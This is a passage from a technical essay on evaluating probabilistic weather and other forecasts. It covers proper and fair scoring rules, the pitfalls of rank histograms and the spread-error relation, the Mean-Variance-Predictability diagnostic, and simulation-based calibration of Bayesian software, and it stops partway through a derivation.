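Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the experimenter used the distance between *p* and *o* instead of its square. With a 30 percent chance of rain, the expected score would be 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 0, so to minimize it a forecaster would have to say that rain was impossible.

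In a testbed, the experimenter knows *q* and can calculate the formula's two terms separately. If *q* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.4, the score is 0.22, of which 0.01 comes from forecast error and 0.21 from chance, so a perfect forecast would score 0.21. Real-world forecasters don't know *q* and have to rely on calibration and sharpness, as *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) explains. They can learn very little from a score of 0.22 alone, since a perfect forecaster of events with a 33 percent chance would also score about 0.22.

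### The logarithmic score and the CRPS

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. A 40 percent forecast of rain scores −ln 0.4 = 0.92 if it rains and −ln 0.6 = 0.51 if it doesn't. The expected score is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

The slope of the expected logarithmic score with respect to *p* is (*p* − *q*)/[*p*(1 − *p*)]. It is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above *q*, so the minimum is again at *p* = *q*. In the example, the expected score is 0.632 for the 40 percent forecast and 0.611 for a forecast equal to *q*.

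The two scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier score can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic score is infinite if the forecast was 0 percent and the event happened. This happens quite often with small ensembles. If the chance of rain is 10 percent, all ten members of an ensemble will be dry about 35 percent of the time, and it will rain on one in ten of those occasions.

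For a quantity such as temperature, the logarithmic score uses the forecast's probability density at the observed value. An ensemble has no density until somebody fits a curve to its members. The CRPS avoids that step. Let *F*(*z*) be the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *z*, and let *y* be the temperature that occurs. Then

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*z*) − 1(*y* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*

where 1(*y* ≤ *z*) equals 1 if *y* is at most *z*, and 0 otherwise. At each threshold *z*, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the event "at most *z* degrees". The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds. Stating the true probability gives the best expected score at every threshold, so stating the true distribution gives the best expected CRPS, and the CRPS is proper. For the same reason, its expected value splits into forecast error and chance just as the Brier score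 does.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend the CRPS as a more robust alternative to the logarithmic score, and give a second form of it that suits ensembles. For *M* members *x*₁ to *x*_M, it becomes

CRPS = (1/*M*) Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *y*| − (1/(2*M*²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|

The first term is the average distance from the members to the truth, and the second is half the average distance between members. If three members forecast 2, 4 and 6 degrees and the temperature is 5, the first term is 1.67 and the second is 0.89, so the CRPS is 0.78 degrees. Without the second term, a forecaster would do best by placing every member at the median, even if she was uncertain. With only one member, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error.

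### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

An average Brier score doesn't show what kind of mistake a forecaster makes. To find out, analysts group the forecasts by their stated probability. Suppose group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* forecasts, with stated probability *p*ₖ, and the event happens in a share *o*ₖ of them. If *ō* is the share across all forecasts, the average Brier score equals

Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

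These terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so zero is best. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate days when the event is more likely from days when it is less likely, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens.

The table compares the two calibrated Oslo forecasters from the first section.

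| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

This split needs only forecasts and outcomes, so it works on real data, but it can count forecast error as uncertainty. In the earlier example, the true chance of rain is 10 percent on half of the days and 50 percent on the other half. A forecaster who always says 30 percent gets the same result as in the first row, with no reliability error and 0.21 of uncertainty. Someone who knows the true probabilities can calculate that chance accounts for only 0.17, the average of *q*(1 − *q*), and that the other 0.04 is forecast error. On real data, nobody would discover this error until somebody made a better forecast.

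### One outcome or many reruns

The expected scores of 0.22 and 0.21 are long-run averages, and the difference between them is hard to see when each question has only one outcome. The 40 percent forecast scores 0.13 better than the correct 30 percent forecast on a rainy day and 0.07 worse on a dry day. On average it scores only 0.01 worse, but the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.092.

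The experimenter needs about 336 independent questions for the average difference to equal two standard errors, because 2 × 0.092/√336 is about 0.01. Even then, the observed difference will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. With 50 questions, the worse forecaster has about a 22 percent chance of getting the better score.

In a testbed, she can replace the single outcome with the frequency of rain over many reruns, as in the first section. If the true probability is 30 percent, the frequency over 1,000 reruns has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/1,000), or about 0.014. A forecast of 40 percent is about seven standard errors from the truth, so one question is enough to show that it is wrong. The expected squared distance between the forecast and the measured frequency is 0.0102, so noise now adds only 0.0002 to the true squared error of 0.01.

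Even two reruns per question are useful when more would take too much computing. If their outcomes are *o*₁ and *o*₂, the product (*p* − *o*₁)(*p* − *o*₂) has an expected value of (*p* − *q*)². The product is very noisy for any one question, but its average over many questions estimates forecast error without the part caused by chance in the outcomes. With only one outcome per question, that estimate requires further assumptions.

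The experimenter also has to decide what to hold fixed in the reruns. In a deterministic weather model, the exact state on Monday determines whether it will rain on Thursday, so restarting from that state would always give 0 or 100 percent. The 41 percent in the earlier Oslo example was the chance of rain given Monday's blurred readings. If the experimenter calculates *q* from more information than the forecaster received, even the best possible forecast will appear to contain errors. The method also assumes that publishing a forecast doesn't change the outcome.

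### The penalty for small ensembles

An ensemble with few members scores worse than a large one even if its model is perfect. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, worked out by how much. Let *D* be the average distance between two different members, which in a perfect ensemble is also the average distance from a member to the truth. The first term of the ensemble CRPS then averages *D*. The second term averages slightly less than *D*/2, because its *M*² pairs include *M* in which a member is compared with itself, at a distance of zero. The expected score is

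*D* − (*D*/2)(1 − 1/*M*) = (*D*/2)(1 + 1/*M*)

An infinitely large ensemble would score *D*/2, so the expected score is 10 percent worse with ten members and 2 percent worse with fifty. This also affects the perfect-model experiments in the previous section. Holding out one of ten members leaves nine to make the forecast, and their expected CRPS is 11 percent above that of an infinite ensemble.

That is large compared with the effect of some serious faults. Roberts and Leutbecher (2024), in *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*, use a formula for the expected CRPS of bell-shaped forecasts:

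(*ε*/√π)(√(2 + 2*s*²) − *s*)

Here *ε* is the typical error of the ensemble average, and *s* is the ensemble's spread divided by that error. A good ensemble has *s* = 1. Halving the spread from this value makes the score only about 8 percent worse. The plain CRPS would therefore rank a very large but badly overconfident ensemble above a perfect one with ten members.

A small ensemble can also look badly calibrated when nothing is wrong with the model. If rain always has a 30 percent chance, and each of ten independent members has a 30 percent chance of predicting it, the forecast probability will vary by chance while the frequency of rain stays at 30 percent. With many forecasts, Ferro and colleagues' result gives a reliability error of about 0.021. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) warns that analysts who overlook this effect may wrongly conclude that a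 forecasting system is unreliable.

Plain scores can reward forecasters for making their ensembles worse. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, considered an event with a 25 percent chance and an ensemble of one member. If the member predicts the event 25 percent of the time, matching the true probability, its expected Brier score is 3/8. If it never predicts the event, its expected score is 1/4, which is better. With four members, the best expected score comes from giving each a 17 percent chance of predicting the event, and with eight members, 21 percent.

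A fair score removes this incentive. It gives the best expected result to an ensemble whose members come from the same distribution as the truth. For the CRPS, the only change is to leave out the comparisons of members with themselves:

fair CRPS = (1/*M*) Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *y*| − (1/(2*M*(*M* − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|

The second term now averages exactly *D*/2, so a perfect ensemble has the same expected score whatever its size. In the three-member example, the score falls from 0.78 to 0.33 degrees.

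*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes a weakness in the fair CRPS. If every member but one matches the truth exactly, the last member can take any value without affecting the score, because its distance from the truth adds as much to the first term as its distance from the other members adds to the second, which is subtracted. This matters most when engineers train a forecasting model to minimise the score. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) therefore introduced an "almost fair" CRPS for training, a weighted average of the two versions with most of the weight on the fair one.

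The adjusted CRPS is guaranteed to be fair only if the ensemble members are independent draws from one distribution, as *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) points out. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) presents a machine-learned weather model whose ensemble members are not independent draws, because the ensemble combines versions of the model trained from different random seeds. The paper therefore reports the ordinary CRPS. It also argues that this score better reflects the forecasts users receive, and notes that the two scores differ little at around 50 members.

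The choice of score depends on whether the experimenter wants to evaluate the ensemble itself or the distribution underlying it. The scoringrules documentation page *Ensemble forecasts* treats scoring the ensemble as issued as the default, because decision-makers have only those members to rely on. It recommends a fair score for judging the underlying distribution. Perfect-model studies that compare forecasting methods usually aim to judge that distribution, especially if the methods use ensembles of different sizes.

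### Forecasters with known faults

Gneiting and colleagues used a simulation with known true probabilities to show why calibration checks need to be paired with a proper score. The simulation first draws a number *μ* from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance 1. In weather forecasting, *μ* would represent everything that anyone could know about today's atmosphere.

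The ideal forecaster sees *μ* and states the correct distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores *μ* and always gives the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. The unfocused forecaster mixes the correct distribution in equal parts with a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random each time. The last forecaster, named after the meteorologist Hamill, picks at random among three forecasts, one half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one with too much spread. The table gives the results over 10,000 rounds.

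| Forecaster | Outcomes inside 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

All four forecasters have almost perfect coverage and pass the usual histogram check of calibration, even though Hamill's forecaster never states the correct distribution. Both scores rank the ideal forecaster first and the climatological forecaster last.

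Knowing the true probabilities also makes it possible to check the simulated scores against exact values. The expected CRPS is 1/√π, or 0.564, for the ideal forecaster and √(2/π), or 0.798, for the climatological forecaster. The climatological forecaster's simulated score of 0.78 is slightly too low, presumably by chance, so even 10,000 outcomes left an error in the second decimal place.

When forecasters are closer in quality, errors like this can change the ranking. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2018), in *Verification*, compared five forecasters, one of whom knew the true distribution. The others each assumed a shape for the distribution and fitted it to 300 training values per forecast. In one experiment, the truth followed a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed to one side. After 1,000 forecasts, the CRPS ranked the true distribution third, behind the fitted Gumbel distribution and another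 with the wrong shape. The logarithmic score, which is more sensitive to shape, ordered the forecasters as expected. After a million forecasts, all the scores put the two Gumbel forecasters ahead. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen advise using several scores and reporting confidence intervals. Someone who knows the true distribution can also calculate each expected score directly, without any outcomes.

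### How many questions a leaderboard needs

Real leaderboards have to rely on outcomes. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a planned comparison of AI agents on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market whose prices serve as the crowd's probabilities. The benchmark subtracts each agent's Brier score from the market's, so a positive result means the agent beat the market.

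To find how many questions this takes, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derived the variance of the score difference on one question. If the market's probability is *b*, the agent's is *p* and the true probability is *q*, the variance is 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)². The 0.092 in the rain example comes from this formula. They assumed that *q* is 50 percent and that the agent and market differ by 15 percentage points, and required an 80 percent chance of detecting the advantage in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

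| Agent's true advantage in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

By the same standard, the rain example would need about 520 questions instead of 336. The bottom row probably overstates the number needed for a very good agent, because it assumes a fixed 15-point gap between the agent and the market. An agent that states the true probabilities and beats the market by 0.005 differs from it by only about 7 points. This smaller gap makes the score difference less noisy, so about 1,240 questions would be enough. More would be needed if the questions depend on each other, such as several about one election.

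Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also simulated a leaderboard with 350 questions, in 50 rounds of seven. Five artificial agents are named after real language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Zhipu AI. The names are only placeholders. None of these models made the forecasts, so the results don't measure how well they predict. The paper's warning about this is easy to miss because the introduction still refers to results from a live evaluation.

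Three of the artificial agents based their forecasts on the true probabilities, and two used the market price with added noise. The first three beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but the standard errors were about 0.0036, so none of their leads was statistically significant. An agent that guessed at random scored about seven standard errors worse than the market. With 350 questions, the leaderboard can identify a random guesser but can't reliably rank good forecasters. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that confirming advantages as small as those in the simulation would take roughly 2,200 to 15,500 questions.

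They also split the simulated Brier scores into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, and attribute one agent's lead to better calibration because its reliability error was the lowest, at 0.005. I doubt that 350 forecasts can support this. With the forecasts divided into ten groups of about 35, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a reliability error of about 0.005 by chance. The simulation contains the true probabilities, so comparing each agent's forecasts with them directly would show whether the leading agent was better calibrated.

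## Calibration checks and what they miss

Real-world forecasters can't compare their probabilities with the true ones, so they pool many forecasts and check calibration, most often with a rank histogram, the spread-error relation or a reliability diagram. Each tests whether the truth behaves like another member of the ensemble. Experiments with simulated truth have shown that an ensemble can have a flat rank histogram and a perfect spread-error relation even when its probabilities are badly wrong.

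### The rank histogram

To make a rank histogram, an analyst sorts the members of each forecast from lowest to highest and notes where the truth falls among them. If three members predict 12, 14 and 17 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 15, the truth ranks third among the four values. The histogram shows how often each rank occurs across all the forecasts.

If the truth and the *n* members are exchangeable, every ordering of them is equally likely. The truth then has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of taking each rank, so the histogram should be flat. Even when nothing is wrong, the truth will sometimes fall outside the whole ensemble. This happens half the time with three members, 18 percent of the time with ten and 4 percent of the time with 50.

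Analysts usually read the histogram by its shape. A slope suggests bias. If the members are too cold, for example, the truth takes the high ranks too often. A U shape means that the truth lies outside the ensemble too often, which suggests that the members are too close together, or underdispersed. A dome suggests that they are too far apart.

These shapes can also appear by chance, especially if successive forecasts resemble each other. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues simulated forecasts and observations from the same distribution over 1,000 time steps. Each value kept 70 percent of the previous value's departure from the mean and added fresh noise. One histogram sloped strongly, although the forecasts had no bias. Twenty repetitions showed that this histogram was an extreme case and that the results as a whole were consistent with a flat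 one. They could not rerun real weather, so they estimated the chance variation for real forecasts by resampling blocks of data about three months long.

### The spread-error relation

The spread-error relation compares the members' distance from their average with the truth's distance from it. For each forecast, the analyst calculates the variance of the *n* members, dividing by *n* − 1, and the squared error of the ensemble average. She then averages both over all forecasts. In a perfect ensemble, the expected values satisfy

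average squared error = ((*n* + 1)/*n*) × average variance

The factor appears because the average of *n* members has its own chance error, as in the hold-out experiments. If the members and the truth scatter around the same centre with variance *s*², the average has variance *s*²/*n* around that centre, so its expected squared difference from the truth is *s*² + *s*²/*n*.

Roberts and Leutbecher write the factor as (*n* + 1)/(*n* − 1) because they divide the variance by *n*. They also found that the way forecasters prepare their data can distort the comparison. Long-range forecasters usually work with anomalies, which are departures from the average of past years. If that average covers only five years and includes the year being scored, it lies too close to that year's outcome. This makes the errors look about 11 percent too small and the ratio of spread to error about 12 percent too high.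 Leaving the scored year out of the average makes the ratio too low. One solution is to calculate each member's anomalies from that member's own past average, so that the members and the truth are treated the same way.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram groups forecasts of an event, such as a temperature above 20 degrees, by their stated probability and plots how often the event happened in each group. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Forecasts from a large ensemble meet this condition when the truth is exchangeable with the ensemble's members. If 30 percent of the members are above 20 degrees, one more member would have a 30 percent chance of being above 20 degrees, and the truth has the same chance.

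As the previous section showed, a small ensemble can look badly calibrated even if its model is perfect. Its line on the reliability diagram is flatter than the diagonal, which looks like overconfidence.

A reliability diagram uses a fixed threshold, such as 20 degrees. But the rank histogram and the spread-error relation use only the truth's position relative to the ensemble members, so they can't show directly whether the ensemble predicts 20 degrees too often.

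### Exchangeability in three conditions

Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, proposed judging ensembles by whether their members are exchangeable with the truth. A full test would require estimating the whole joint distribution, which takes far more data than forecasters usually have. Dirkson and Buehner therefore work with exchangeability "up to second order", which involves only means, variances and covariances. If the members are already exchangeable with each other, the truth must meet three conditions:

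1. The members and the truth have the same mean.
2. They have the same variance.
3. The covariance between two members equals the covariance between a member and the truth.

These means and variances are climatological, taken over the whole set of forecasts. If all the variables are jointly normal, the three conditions are enough for full exchangeability.

The third condition is easier to interpret in terms of two correlations. The correlation between two members, *r*, measures potential predictability, and the correlation between a member and the truth, *R*, measures actual predictability. When the variances are equal, the condition becomes *r* = *R*.

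An ensemble's average variance depends on *r* as well as on the members' climatological variance *σ*ₓ²:

average ensemble variance = *σ*ₓ²(1 − *r*)

Members that vary widely from day to day can therefore stay close together on any one day, as long as they move together.

When a testbed holds out each ensemble member in turn as the truth, the rank check and the spread-error check always succeed, so passing them is not evidence of good calibration. If ten runs from the same start each serve as the truth once, one is the lowest, one is the second lowest, and so on, so each rank occurs exactly once whatever the runs contain. The spread-error relation also holds exactly, because in this setup it is an algebraic identity. The checks become informative when the truth comes from a different model, or when the forecaster adjusts the ensemble before issuing probabilities.

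### When the errors cancel

Dirkson and Buehner derived what happens to the spread-error relation when the conditions fail. Let Δ*μ* be the members' mean minus the truth's mean, and Δ*σ*² the members' variance minus the truth's variance. Let ΔΣ be the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. After multiplying the average ensemble variance by (*n* + 1)/*n* and subtracting the average squared error, they found an expected difference of

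−(Δ*μ*)² + Δ*σ*² − 2ΔΣ

A perfect ensemble gives zero because all three terms are zero. But the total can also be zero if the terms cancel.

To see how other checks would respond, they simulated 100,000 forecasts with 50 members each. The truth had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and all the variables were jointly normal. In one experiment, the members had the correct mean but a variance of 4.00. The covariance was 3.30 between two members and 1.80 between a member and the truth, so *r* = 3.30/4.00 = 0.825 and *R* = 1.80/(2 × 1) = 0.90. Each member was more strongly correlated with the truth than with another member, a pattern that climate scientists call the signal-to-noise paradox when they find it in real forecasts.

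The average ensemble variance is 4.00 − 3.30 = 0.70, so a perfect ensemble would have an average squared error of (51/50) × 0.70 = 0.714. The actual expected error is

0.70/50 + 1.00 + 3.30 − 2 × 1.80 = 0.714

The match is exact because the variance bias of 3.00 cancels twice the covariance bias of 1.50. The rank histogram was also flat, apart from small random variation.

The flat histogram follows from the assumption of joint normality. The truth's rank depends on its distance from the ensemble average and on the members' scatter around that average. In this experiment, as in a perfect normal ensemble, the two are independent and the distance has a variance of 0.714, so the ranks must have the same distribution in both cases.

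But the individual forecasts are poor. When the ensemble average is 2, the members scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.84, while the experiment's settings imply that the truth averages only 1.09, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The truth is therefore almost always near the low end of the ensemble. When the average is −2, the truth is near the high end, and when it is 0, the truth is near the middle. Over all the forecasts, the truth falls at each rank equally often.

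The consequences are worst for extremes. The truth exceeds 1.64 in 5 percent of cases, but a member exceeds it 21 percent of the time, so the forecast probabilities are on average four times too high. When the ensemble average is 2, the forecast probability is about 66 percent, but the true chance is roughly one in ten thousand. Forecasts of whether the truth will exceed its median have the opposite fault. When the ensemble average is 0.5, they give a 72 percent probability to an event that happens 97 percent of the time. Dirkson and Buehner saw both faults clearly in the reliability diagrams.

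A proper score would also reveal this ensemble's flaws if there were a better forecast to compare it with. Its expected CRPS is about 0.47, not much better than the 0.56 for always forecasting the truth's long-run distribution. Someone who knew the covariances could shrink the ensemble average by 46 percent, attach the correct uncertainty, and score about 0.08. Without that comparison, a score of 0.47 would not look suspicious. Even the reliability component of the CRPS, which is meant to isolate calibration errors, was close to zero.

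The members can also vary too little. In another experiment, their variance was 0.60, and the truth usually lay among the most extreme members whenever the ensemble average was far from normal. The spread-error relation and the rank histogram again looked perfect. Given the variances, the event that occurs 5 percent of the time would receive an average forecast probability of under 2 percent.

Dirkson and Buehner then repeated the test over a grid of settings, with *R* fixed at 0.8. They varied the members' standard deviation from a quarter to four times that of the truth, and *r* − *R* from −0.15 to 0.15. The spread-error relation, the rank histogram and the CRPS component all looked perfect along a curve through the grid, although only one point on that curve represented a reliable ensemble.

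### A U shape with too much spread

A check can correctly detect a fault and still lead analysts to the wrong repair. In a perfect ensemble with *r* = *R* = 0.9, doubling each member's departure from the long-run average raises the average ensemble variance from 0.1 to 0.4, but it raises the squared error of the ensemble average from about 0.1 to about 1. The truth then falls outside the ensemble too often, which produces the U-shaped histogram that analysts associate with too little spread.

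In an earlier version of their work on this case, Marzban and colleagues proposed abandoning the rank histogram because correlations made it misleading about the members' climatological variance. They withdrew the proposal after the meteorologist Wilks argued that the histogram correctly measures the ensemble's dispersion on individual days, and that they had used it for the wrong purpose. Wilks concluded that the ensemble in this case was underdispersed.

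Dirkson and Buehner dispute that conclusion. An underdispersed ensemble would need more spread to become reliable, but the correct repair here is to halve every departure again, which reduces the ensemble variance from 0.4 to 0.1. An analyst who follows the usual reading would instead add random noise until spread matched error, raising the variance to 1.0, ten times the correct value. The histogram would become flat and the spread-error relation would hold, but the forecasts would be worse than before.

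This matters because forecasting centres often tune their ensembles by comparing spread with error. The usual reading of too much spread, that it should be reduced, is safer. In every setting Dirkson and Buehner tested where spread exceeded error, the right correction did reduce the spread, though they caution that the ensemble average may need rescaling as well.

### Hamill's counterexample

Hamill showed in 2001 that a flat rank histogram can come from a mixture of bad forecasts. In Gneiting and colleagues' version, described in the previous section, the forecaster picks at random from three distributions: one too high, one too low, and one too wide, with a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

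The faults nearly cancel when the analyst pools the results. With a perfect forecast, the truth would fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution 10 percent of the time. It falls there 22 percent of the time when the forecast is too high, 4 percent when it is too low, and 5 percent when it is too wide, for an average of 10.1 percent. Gneiting and colleagues calculated that the pooled cumulative frequencies are never off by more than 0.32 percentage points. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard test of uniformity, would need about 180,000 forecasts before a deviation that small reached its 5 percent threshold.

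Hamill's forecaster needs three different faults in the right proportions, so the example could seem contrived. The ensemble with a variance of 4.00 has the same faulty relationship with the truth throughout, and a modelling centre could produce something similar without noticing.

One remedy is to sort the forecasts into groups, for instance by whether the ensemble average is high or low, and draw a histogram for each group. This would expose the ensemble with excess variance. But *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles* warns that sorting can make a perfect ensemble look faulty. Suppose the forecasts have no skill, so the truth and ten members are independent draws from one distribution. If an analyst keeps only the cases where the members' average is unusually high, she selects for high members but not for a high truth, so the truth will tend to rank low. In a testbed, she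 can avoid this by sorting on the average of extra runs that are not in the ensemble she is checking.

### Checking the three conditions directly

Dirkson and Buehner recommend measuring the conditions separately, so that errors in one cannot hide errors in another. Their diagnostic, the Mean-Variance-Predictability decomposition, gives the mean bias, the variance bias and *r* − *R* for each location and lead time. When using real observations, the analyst first subtracts the variance due to measurement error, because otherwise the truth would look more variable and less predictable than it is.

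The table applies the diagnostic to the examples above and to one more of their experiments, in which the members were too cold and slightly too variable. The values follow from each example's settings. The truth has a variance of 2 in Hamill's example and 1 in the others.

| Ensemble | Mean bias | Variance bias | *r* − *R* | Adjusted spread minus error | Rank histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
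| Too cold, slightly too variable | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0 | Sloped and domed |
| Variance of 4.00 | 0 | 3.00 | −0.075 | 0 | Flat |
| Variance of 0.60 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.07 | 0 | Flat |
| Doubled departures | 0 | 3.00 | 0 | −0.60 | U-shaped |
| Doubled departures plus noise | 0 | 3.60 | −0.06 | 0 | Flat |
| Hamill's forecaster | 0 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.06 | Nearly flat |

The variance bias is nonzero in every row, including those where both older checks detect no problem. In the example with doubled departures, the diagnostic also indicates the right correction, since *r* − *R* is zero and only the size of the departures is wrong.

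To find out whether such cancellation happens outside idealized experiments, Dirkson and Buehner examined Canada's operational 20-member global ensemble. They took its five-day temperature forecasts for North America, at just under a kilometre above sea level, from mid-July to mid-September. They used the Canadian weather service's own analysis of the atmosphere as the truth.

In a large region of the southeastern United States, the forecasts usually varied much more than the analysis, but the covariance bias offset this excess variance almost completely. With the mean bias removed, spread matched error and the rank histogram was approximately flat. Yet the forecasts gave too high a probability to temperatures in the top 5 percent. Unlike in the simulated example, *r* mostly exceeded *R*, so the members predicted each other better than they predicted the atmosphere.

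Two summer months are too short a record to show how common near-perfect cancellation is. Partial cancellation may be common, however, because the variance and covariance biases generally had the same sign, including in other regions, at other heights and for other variables.

The new diagnostic can miss differences in the shapes of the distributions, because means, variances and correlations can all match even if, for example, real rainfall is more skewed than the forecasts. The estimates also need plenty of data. With 12 independent start years, as in climpred's demonstration, the standard error of the estimated variance of the truth would be about 43 percent of the true variance. A forecaster who ignores the weather and always draws members from the correct long-run distribution will also meet all three conditions, with *r* = *R* = 0.

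None of these checks covers the relationship between different quantities. Suppose Oslo and Bergen each have a 30 percent chance of heavy rain, and the chance of heavy rain in both is 25 percent because one storm usually hits both. An ensemble that gets each city's chance right but treats the cities as independent will put the chance of heavy rain in both at 9 percent, yet each city's rank histogram will be flat. *Casting Light on Dependency Structures in Ensemble Forecasts* (2025) extends the rank histogram to two dimensions to examine such dependence.

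### Simulation-based calibration

Statisticians use the rank histogram to test software as well as forecasts. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for a model's unknown parameters, and updates it with data to get a posterior. Most realistic models have no exact formula for the posterior, so software produces random draws that should follow it. A programming mistake or a poor approximation can make those draws wrong without any visible sign.

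Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, proposed a test with simulated truth:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model with that value.
3. Fit the model to the simulated data and collect the posterior draws.
4. Count how many draws lie below the true value. This is its rank.
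5. Repeat with new parameter values and make a histogram of the ranks.

If the software is correct, the histogram should be flat. Among simulated cases that produce the same data, the true parameters follow the exact posterior. Correct software draws from that same posterior, so the true parameter is exchangeable with the draws, just as the truth is exchangeable with the members of a perfect ensemble. With 100 draws per fit, each rank from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

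A single simulated truth is not enough to check calibration. Suppose a parameter has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement of it has an error variance of 1. The true value is 0 and the measurement is 2.1. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which puts the truth 1.5 standard deviations away. If a coding mistake had set both variances to 10, the standard deviation would be 2.24 and the truth would be only half a standard deviation away, so the faulty code would appear to do better. Talts and colleagues use this example but miscalculate the standard deviations as 0.5 and 5, though their argument doesn't depend on those values.

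*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) gives another reason to use many simulated truths. Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior, not for each parameter value. If the prior is centred on 0 and the true value is 3, even correct software will pull its estimates towards 0 every time.

Talts and colleagues used the test to detect several kinds of error. When they simulated a regression slope from a prior with a standard deviation of 10 but fitted the model with a prior standard deviation of 1, the histogram was U-shaped. A fast approximation called ADVI gave strongly biased slopes even for a simple linear regression, while a slower and more accurate algorithm produced a flat histogram. Another approximation, INLA, had a slight bias in a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. The histogram from 1,000 simulated datasets looked fine, and the bias became visible only when they plotted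 the cumulative frequencies. They judged INLA good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4 percent, but not for a country where it was 0.1 percent.

Correct algorithms can also produce uneven histograms. Many generate draws in a chain, with each draw resembling the one before, which creates spikes at the ends of the histogram. Talts and colleagues therefore keep only widely spaced draws. They also recommend combining neighbouring ranks until there are about 20 simulated datasets per bar. The method takes a lot of computing because the analyst has to fit the model to every simulated dataset, but the fits can run in parallel.

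The method's name is slightly misleading, and *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) adds the word "checking" because the procedure measures departures from calibration without correcting them. The paper also emphasizes that the errors the test can detect depend on which quantity is ranked. Software that ignored the data and returned draws from the prior would produce a flat histogram for the parameter, since the true value also came from the prior. The analyst could catch this error by ranking each value's distance from the average of the data. The true value would usually be closer than the draws, so the histogram would no longer be flat.

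The test also averages over the whole prior, so it covers many datasets that look nothing like the real one. An algorithm might work for most of them but fail on the real one. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that checks whether the inference works conditional on the observed data.

Simulation-based calibration tests the computation but not the model, because the simulated data come from the same model that the software fits. Suppose an analyst assumes that the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles at a constant rate. She draws doubling times from her prior, simulates measurements, fits the trend and gets a flat rank histogram, which shows that her code fits constant-rate trends correctly. The histogram would be flat whether or not real progress speeds up, and if progress does speed up, her 90 percent intervals may miss most of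 the outcomes. To test how well her method works when progress accelerates, she has to simulate the truth from a model with accelerating progress and still fit the constant-rate trend, as in a nonidentical twin experiment.

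## What a result in the simulated world says about the real one

Perfect-model experiments measure potential predictability, but people who use forecasts care about actual predictability. Researchers usually treat the first as an upper limit on the second, although some ensembles predict the real world better than they predict their own runs. The usual reasoning is that a forecast of the real weather has all the limits of a simulated forecast and also suffers from the model's errors, so it should do worse. Lorenz's 1982 comparison fits this reasoning, because errors grew faster against the atmosphere than within the model.

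### When the simulated limit holds

A little algebra shows what the usual reading assumes. Suppose a forecaster has certain information at the start of a season. The signal is the average outcome given that information, and the noise is everything else. Let *S*ₘ be the signal's share of the variance in the model's runs, *S*ᵣ its share in the real world, and *c* the correlation between the model's signal and the real one. The average of a very large ensemble equals the model's signal, so

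correlation of the ensemble average with another run of the model = √*S*ₘ

correlation of the ensemble average with reality = *c*√*S*ᵣ

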